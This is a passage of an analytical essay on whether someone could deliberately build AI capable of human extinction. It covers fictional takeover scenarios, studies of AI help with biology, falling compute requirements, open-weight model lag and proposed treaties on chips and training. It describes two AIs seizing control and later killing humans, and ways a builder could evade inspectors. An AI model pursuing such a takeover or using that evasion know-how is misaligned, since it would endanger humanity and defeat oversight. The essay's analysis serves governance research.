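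In the story about states, countries hand control of their borders to fleets of millions of drones with built-in rules for retaliation. One violation triggers the next until the drones fight a world war that kills almost everyone. In the story about institutions, robotics companies become self-sufficient and go to war with governments. One company secretly develops a pathogen and vaccinates its own staff. It then releases the pathogen and tries to use the vaccine to bargain for its staff's safety, but the bargaining fails and most humans die.

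The story about individuals is the closest to the case of someone building unsafe AI on purpose. In it, people use realistic simulated worlds for entertainment, some of them compete to commit the worst simulated atrocities, and the desire to destroy humanity becomes more common. Several groups then rehearse a global attack in simulation until they have removed every flaw from the plan, and carry it out.

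Much of what the authors call intentional would not count as a deliberate attempt at extinction. They borrow the legal idea of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person and accidentally kills many has still committed murder. The drone war therefore counts as intentional even though no government in the story wants humanity to die. The company with the pathogen is a borderline case, because its leaders want to survive but are willing to risk everyone else's lives.

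The stories show that such outcomes are conceivable, but Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to them. The story about individuals skips the step that RAND examined most closely. Its attackers succeed because they have learned to avoid every failure by practicing in simulation, but a simulation can reveal only the problems its designers knew to include. Critch and Tsimerman also do not explain how the attackers reach isolated survivors. They write that "most or all" humans die, which would meet their definition of omnicide but not RAND's definition of extinction.

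Their story about an AI with its own intent to kill answers one of RAND's objections. Two AI systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots, and win a war with the help of human allies. The surviving humans live comfortably under their rule while the AIs build an economy that can run without people. By the time the AIs kill the survivors, they no longer need human maintenance crews, and the survivors have no power to resist. An AI following a builder's instructions could take the same course, so the builder might not need a weapon able to kill everyone at once. The builder would instead need an AI capable of taking over the world, which may be much harder to obtain.

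### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen is more concerned that someone will discover an easier method, a cheap "recipe for ruin" that could end humanity. He also considers a looser definition, which includes recipes that would kill more than 90 per cent of people. About 800 million people could survive such a recipe, so it might not count as an extinction threat under RAND's approach. He says nobody yet knows of such a recipe.

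A scarce ingredient can protect people from a weapon even when the knowledge of how to build it has spread, as with nuclear weapons. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After McPhee published Taylor's remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs. Nielsen suggests that nobody has built these bombs because fissile material is still hard to get.

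Anything that reproduces itself would be more worrying, since its maker would not need a large supply. Nielsen cites a strain of myxoma virus that kills nearly every European rabbit it infects as evidence that a very lethal virus is biologically possible. The example is evidence about lethality (*f* in the earlier formula), but it does not show that any virus could reach every member of a species, let alone every human.

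Mirror bacteria are a better candidate for overcoming that obstacle. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be a copy of an ordinary one with every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize it, and that it would therefore spread unchecked through the natural world and drive many species extinct. Isolation would protect people far less from such an organism than from a human disease, because isolated communities still depend on plants, animals and soil.

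Nielsen describes how many researchers working on some of the basic elements of mirror life jointly warned of the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Their decision is significant because they had pursued the work out of scientific curiosity and were well placed to judge the risk. But nobody has made a mirror organism, so their warning is a prediction, and nobody has tested how far such an organism would spread or whether it would kill every human being.

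A sceptic could reply that this worry is about scientific ingenuity in general and has little to do with AI. Nielsen agrees, but answers that a superintelligence could quickly uncover dangerous knowledge that people might otherwise take centuries to find, or never find.

### How much AI helps an attacker today

AI models now do very well on written tests of biological knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about why experiments fail. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

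The novices' score comes from a larger study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices did not use much of what the models could offer.

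Laboratory work has proved much harder to improve with AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

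So few people succeeded that we can learn little from this comparison. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated both rates, predicting 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

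Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. But they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison.

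Participants may have done poorly partly because laboratory work requires practical skills that people cannot learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* attributes this finding to an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The errors make the trial less reassuring about the future, because better models could give better advice even if people's practical skills stayed the same.

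The trial ended in August 2025, and companies have released much more capable models since then. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, since the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

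Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because AI may bring experts within reach of a dangerous capability first. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a 2026 trial of biologists with PhD-level expertise. In written exercises on virology and catastrophic biological scenarios, those with AI scored 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, but no plan was fully viable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can increasingly run parts of the biological design process themselves. This gives more people access to specialist design tools and lets experts test many more designs.

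Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. Skilled scientists did the laboratory work, and viruses that infect bacteria are very different from ones that could cause a human pandemic. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen by itself.

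### What a superintelligence would change

Researchers have not demonstrated anything close to an AI that could kill everyone. The argument that one could is based on what a superintelligence would be able to do. Nielsen argues that anyone who could build one artificial mind beyond Einstein's level could run a million copies, each a thousand times faster. He expects this to cause a sudden jump in what an individual can do, unless something keeps individuals from using such systems.

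An AI that thinks faster than humans would still have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built, and its experiments could fail for reasons that nobody could have predicted. Nielsen avoids part of this difficulty by defining superintelligence as a system that can outperform humans at virtually any cognitive task and is also exceptionally capable of building and operating in the physical world. RAND treats gaining those physical abilities as an obstacle that an AI would still have to overcome. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the AI would have highly capable robots or enough human helpers. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' computer systems during tests, but stolen passwords would be of limited help to an AI that needs to run a chemical plant for years.

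An AI could wait for the robots. It could behave normally, earn money and gain control of important industries before harming anyone, much as the AIs do in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Waiting would be risky, because somebody might discover its purpose or build a more powerful system in the meantime. Its builder might also be arrested, die or change his mind, though his death or change of mind would matter less once the AI could act without him.

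Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction justifies halting AI development, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would also help against human attackers and natural outbreaks, so they would be worthwhile even if his doubts about AI are correct. They would do little against a recipe for ruin that nobody has yet imagined.

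## What it takes to build one, and how fast the requirement falls

Nobody has built an AI able to kill everyone, so the exact requirements are unknown. But companies know what it took to build their most capable models, and someone building unsafe AI on purpose would use the same resources: chips, electricity, data, skilled people, money and time. How much of each they would need depends mostly on whether they train their own model or take someone else's.

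### Taking a model or training one

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Producing the file is very expensive, but anyone who has it can run the model without repeating the training. Some companies publish their weights. Others guard them, so a builder would have to steal them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect that rival companies, states and major terrorist groups may try to do so.

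A builder who takes this route needs no large training run and little data of his own. He could often remove the model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and running the model can be cheap too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

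The largest models need more hardware than most people own. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, as too large to run locally in practice. A builder could rent servers, but he would pay for every copy he ran, and the million copies of a superintelligence that Nielsen imagines would need many chips. Still, the scarcest input on this route is the model itself, because no published model is known to be capable of causing extinction. A builder who relies on other people's work has to wait until somebody trains such a model and then releases or loses it.

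Training a model from scratch takes all six inputs at once, though a developer can use fewer chips by running them for longer. An H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing power, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 chips about a month. Renting them at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost between $1.4 million and $2.1 million, and they would draw a little over a megawatt, including cooling. A run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than four months and cost between $640 million and $960 million.

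Money and chips are therefore the scarcest inputs for a private group that wants to match the largest training runs. At 10^24 FLOP, a rich person could afford the training run, and skill becomes harder to find than money. Pilz and colleagues stress that training on this scale is a difficult engineering problem and that having a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. The leading companies employ many of the people who can do it and have become reluctant to publish their methods. They also spend heavily on data, some of which they commission from specialist firms. A government could buy most of this, given time, but it could not buy a method for training a superintelligence, because nobody has one today.

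Developers can also combine the two routes through distillation, in which they train a small model on the output of a stronger one. This takes much less compute than learning from raw text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the compute. A builder who could not afford to train a strong model might copy many of its capabilities this way.

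### A shrinking requirement

Suppose that somebody has reached a certain capability with *C*₀ operations of training compute, and that better methods divide the requirement by *g* every year. After *t* years, the same capability requires

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

and a builder who can afford *C* operations has to wait ln(*C*₀/*C*) / ln(*g*) years for his chance.

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is a convenient example because its training run was so large, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. There is no evidence that Grok-3 could cause extinction, and the example does not assume that it could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, though it acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model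 would take. The compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok-3 would have to fall 460-fold to reach the treaty's limit.

Published estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to factors of 5.3 to 1.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) reported rates that were "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work", which a *g* of 6 represents below. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025) estimated 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method.

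The cost in dollars falls faster than the requirement in FLOP because chips also get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Basis | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost has fallen 460-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
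| 6 | Illustrates Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.4 |

### Why the estimates of *g* differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The MIRI estimate also includes the effects of distillation and of post-training, which has made models much better at reasoning. It measures "catch-up", meaning how quickly the resources needed to reproduce a capability fall once somebody has demonstrated it. This is the rate that matters for a builder who follows the leading companies. It is probably faster than the rate at which better methods push the leaders forward, because a follower can learn from the leader's model.

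To measure catch-up, the author chose a series of levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead assumes a formula relating capability to compute and attributes whatever compute doesn't explain to better methods. That involves more assumptions, and the crucial number in the formula came from only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Ho's team, which wrote that paper, also tried drawing lines. Their results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered the method unreliable.

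MIRI's lines have the same problem, with slopes ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion beneath *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* on the forum LessWrong, a critic argued that this spread discredits the method and that the result depended on two inefficient models, Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The author removed both and still got 16-fold a year by one average and 44-fold by the other, and the critic withdrew the point about the two models. The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and that newer models do more of their computing when they answer a question, which makes their training look more efficient than it is. The two then forecast how far the compute needed for one particular capability would fall in a year. The author said 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold, so they disagreed much less about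 the rate than about the method.

A trend line for required compute can easily mislead. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 lists Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, with a speculative estimate of 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and a score of 147.4 on the institute's capabilities index. Sixteen days later, the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that had used about a hundredth of the compute and scored 145.8, a difference well within the margin of error. Grok 4 had used far more compute than its score required, so the gap does not mean that methods improved a hundredfold in sixteen days.

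For the same reason, the waiting times in the example may be too long. *C*₀ should be the least compute with which anyone can reach a capability today, and the first model to reach it may have used much more. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, which used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly outscored Grok 4. From there, the requirement has to fall only about sixfold to reach 10^24 FLOP, which takes 1.6 years at *g* = 3 and about five months at *g* = 60.

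There are also reasons to favour the lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with other researchers' estimate of about threefold, derived from the falling price of using open models. The Epoch newsletter's author estimates about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but finds even this hard to explain. At tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two models are not very different in design. Much of the gain may have come from better data.

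Some of this progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares today's standard design, the transformer, with the older kind of network it replaced. At around 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together made training only about 8 times as efficient. The gain grew with the size of the run, and extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP puts it above 20,000-fold. If this is right, someone training a small model on a few chips has gained much less from progress than the headline rates suggest. That would be little reassurance against a builder who has the compute for 10^24 FLOP, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude that nobody tested.

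### Whether defenders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given capability costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability over time, so the people with the largest budgets also advance. In their model, the biggest spenders discover each dangerous capability first, followed by medium-sized companies and then individuals. By the time an individual has the capability, the biggest spenders have something better.

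If everyone learns of the new methods and nobody changes their spending, a company with 460 times a builder's compute still has 460 times as much when the builder reaches the company's old capability, whatever the value of *g*. But *g* determines how long the company and everyone else have had to prepare, which is more than five years at *g* = 3 and eighteen months at *g* = 60. Some preparations, such as finding flaws in software, speed up as AI improves, but others, such as building vaccine factories, may not speed up nearly as much.

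The gap in compute between the leading companies and everyone else has been growing, because the leaders have increased their spending much faster. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. The leaders also keep many of their improvements to themselves.

But a lead protects people only if the stronger AI can stop the weaker one, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that it always can. Even a very capable protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. The lead would also shrink if AI approached a ceiling where more compute added little useful capability, because the leaders would stall while everyone else caught up. There is also a kind of ceiling on the capability an attacker needs to cause extinction, since an AI that can kill everyone does not have to get any better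 at it.

The access effect starts only once somebody has built the dangerous system, so until then the formula has no value for *C*₀. This gives the first developers unusual influence, because they decide what to publish and how much warning to give. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that developers can overlook a dangerous capability, which is then discovered only after the public has the model.

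### How far published models lag behind

A builder who can't yet afford to train a good enough model can use one that somebody else has published. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On cyberattacks, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched closed models from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

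Later figures are similar. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the successor model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months before. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These numbers show no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, so the general gap seems to have widened slightly while AISI's gap on cyberattacks narrowed.

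The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* reports that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, so four months would become nearly eight. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at the time, significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. In a joint test by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels of a software exploitation test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

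Even eight months is much shorter than the eighteen months in the fastest row of the earlier table. If companies keep publishing strong models, a builder can probably download a given capability well before he could afford to train it. Many downloaded models will also soon run on modest equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A lag that seems short to defenders already has consequences. In October 2026, Epoch researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

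The lag depends on business decisions that companies can change, though. It exists because a few companies, most of them Chinese, train models close to the frontier and give them away. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has been growing, and Meta has moved from open releases to a closed model. A company that believed its model could kill everyone would have a strong reason not to publish it. But a company that published such a model by mistake could not take it back, because people would already have copies.

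### Whether there is a floor

The compute requirement cannot keep falling sixtyfold a year. After five years at that rate, matching Grok-3 would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 25 minutes. Either progress slows long before then, or the requirement reaches a floor, *C*min, the least compute that any method could need.

If training a superintelligence could never take less than 10^27 FLOP, it would cost more than a billion dollars at the rental prices assumed earlier, and only cheaper hardware would lower that cost. If the minimum were 10^22 FLOP, sixteen H100s could train one in under three weeks. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

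People usually guess at the minimum computation needed by looking at the human brain. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person would reach adult competence on roughly 10^24 operations. This is less than 0.25% of the estimate for training Grok-3, which suggests that today's methods are far from the best possible.

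But neurons do not perform arithmetic operations, and converting their activity into FLOP requires assumptions that can raise or lower the answer by a factor of a hundred or more. The calculation also leaves out evolution. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, whereas an AI model starts from random numbers. If developers had to repeat some of that process, the true figure would be far higher, although they might avoid this by copying what evolution found or by starting from an existing model. Finally, the calculation is for the intelligence of an adult human, which is not enough to kill everyone by thought alone. Going from there to superintelligence might take little extra compute or an enormous amount.

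More fundamentally, the brain cannot tell us the minimum computation needed for human intelligence. It shows that a certain amount is enough, but another system might need less. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates how much compute an AI would need to transform the economy, has the same limitation, so Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound and shifts the estimate downwards.

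For another comparison, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces many families of ordinary algorithms over several decades. In the 1970s, researchers improved about a third of the families then known. The rate fell in later decades, possibly because some algorithms were already as good as they could theoretically be. For certain problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps any method needs in the worst case. Nobody has a comparable proof for intelligence, or even a definition precise enough to base one on.

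The requirement probably has a floor, but there is no good reason to think it is high enough to keep a superintelligence out of private hands. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows human-level intelligence in a device that uses too little power to stand out on an electricity bill, though no one yet knows how to build it.

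## Controlling chips and data centres

Governments can count AI chips and lock them up, even though they cannot inspect people's intentions. Because limits on chips apply to everyone, they might stop someone from building unsafe AI on purpose even if nobody suspects that person. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software is much harder to control, since anyone can copy it for almost nothing and send it abroad.

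Very few companies can make AI hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them. The most advanced factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, which each weigh 200 tons and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, though he called this speculative. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.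 However, China already makes some of its own AI chips.

An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and usually gets it through transmission lines that satellites can photograph. A builder who needed that many chips would find them hard to buy and even harder to hide.

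### The agreement MIRI proposes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They mainly fear an AI that escapes its developers' control, but the treaty would also cover people who build unsafe AI on purpose. It presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is meant to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a builder intended.

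The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Their first job would be to find existing chips. Every government would order owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, then check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared clusters.

Clusters above the limit would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could reach quickly. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, though they would still own them. The draft gives governments 120 days to do all this, but its more detailed schedule is less ambitious. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would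 take two years to find the smallest clusters.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

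The rules for training depend on how much compute a developer uses:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. The developer has to show them the code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

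Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training compute instead. They set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they think models trained with less are safe under 2025 methods. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of the time, used about three times as much.

People could still run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish running a model from training one. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so slow connections between groups of chips would hamper training but leave most other uses unaffected. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to see whether the results matched. Scher describes all this as early-stage research. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were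 doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

Chips might eventually be able to report what they are being used for. Today's chips are not secure enough for this, because a government that owns them could tamper with them. Scher and colleagues expect good solutions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement would depend on inspectors and cameras inside the data centres.

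### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster that could legally escape monitoring has 16 H100s. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and the 40 per cent use assumed earlier, it performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At this rate the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at 50 per cent of their maximum speed.

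The table uses the 40 per cent figure and shows how the time changes with cluster size. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 3 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 29 days | Unclear |
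| 100 | 70 kW | 9.5 months | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kW | 5 years | Challenging |

Scher and colleagues therefore had to compromise. A higher limit would let people break the training ban sooner, and a lower one would make inspectors look for clusters they have little hope of finding. An earlier draft set the limit at eight H100s, which would have doubled the time needed for an illegal run.

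An illegal run is still possible under the limit, but it takes two to five years, which is far too long for a company in a race. A deliberate builder has no rival to beat and might be willing to wait, but would have no spare chips for trial runs and might discover a mistake only after years of work.

The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, work that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one in about two and a half years. The agreement therefore also bans research into such methods.

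### Aguirre's higher limits

Aguirre would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also cap any AI system's speed at 10^20 FLOP per second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Developers would have to report systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or running faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s.

No known model had exceeded his training cap when he proposed it in March 2025. He wants to prevent a runaway superintelligence but still let companies build weaker systems under licences and strict legal liability. Liability gives a company a good reason to be careful, but it cannot deter someone who expects everyone to die, because nobody would be left to sue.

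The reporting rule would also exempt a private builder with slightly fewer than 1,000 H100s, who could approach 10^25 FLOP in about ten months for roughly $14 million to $21 million at the rental prices used earlier. That is more compute than it took to train Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4.

In other ways Aguirre's caps are stricter than MIRI's. He counts a larger model's training towards that of any smaller model distilled from it, so nobody could use distillation to get under the cap. MIRI's agreement mostly permits running existing models, but his speed limit covers that too, which matters if the danger comes from running a million copies of an existing model.

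Aguirre relies more on the chips to enforce the rules. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages to an authority he calls a "governor". The governor could license a fixed amount of computing, after which the chip would stop until it received new permission. The governor could also restrict which other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster.

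The same key could help to locate a chip. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives *t* milliseconds after a query is sent, the chip must be within 150*t* kilometres of the sender, because the signal had to travel there and back. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. Queries from several stations could narrow down the position. Knowing the position would not reveal what the chip is doing.

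Aguirre thinks that chips already on sale have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less confident, partly because they want chips that a hostile government could not alter. Both may be right, since a small cult would find it much harder to defeat a chip's security than a government would. Scher and colleagues expect tracking through a chip's built-in software to work best against private groups. But existing chips would need an update, and their owners could refuse to install it.

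### What a chip limit misses

Limits on training work best against a builder who has to train a powerful model from scratch, and do much less against someone who downloads one. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the published models, and hope only to prevent them from improving the models greatly.

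Even that would allow dangerous changes. Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars on the further training in their pandemic experiment. At the rental prices used earlier, that sum buys about 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the amount that would require approval.

Scher and colleagues therefore insist that the world must stop before anyone trains a model capable of causing a catastrophe. If such a model already existed, governments would have to control who runs AI as well as who trains it, which would be more invasive. The agreement would also fail if somebody learned to build powerful AI with little computing power or without specialized chips.

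### Hiding from inspectors

A company that trains models for profit would probably declare its chips, because it has lawyers, staff and customers. Someone building unsafe AI on purpose would not, so declarations and payments for handing chips over would do little to find that person. The authorities would need another way to find the chips.

A government might hide a large data centre inside a mountain, but supplying it with electricity would be hard. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need twenty. It concludes that governments could find every relevant data centre as long as training a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips.

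That condition looks weak for a builder who is content to stay slightly behind the leading companies. At 40 per cent use, 1,000 H100s would need less than six months to match the number of operations used to train Kimi K2.5. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips and useless for finding one of 100. For smaller clusters they rely mainly on sales records, informants, undercover police and surveillance of the black market. These methods could work against a builder who has to buy chips from strangers or recruit helpers, but they would be less effective against one who already owns the chips and works alone.

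The agreement treats chips in different places as one cluster if their owner connects them to do the same job, so splitting the work between many small sites would not make it legal. But inspectors would have to discover the connection, and they might see only a few chips at any one site. Slow links currently make large training runs spread across sites inefficient. Scher warns that this protection would weaken if people got better at training over slow links. The agreement would ban research on how to do that.

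Tracking every new chip would not account for the ones already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips nobody is monitoring, however small a share of the total they are. They disagree with people who say old chips hardly matter because new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure, or 1,000 chips, could reach the prohibited level in a month.

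A government that secretly built a dangerous AI would have further advantages, because it would control the police and many of the records. The other members could demand an inspection, interview engineers and use their own spies. Scher thinks it would be hard to verify another country's search for small clusters.

### What the smuggling cases show

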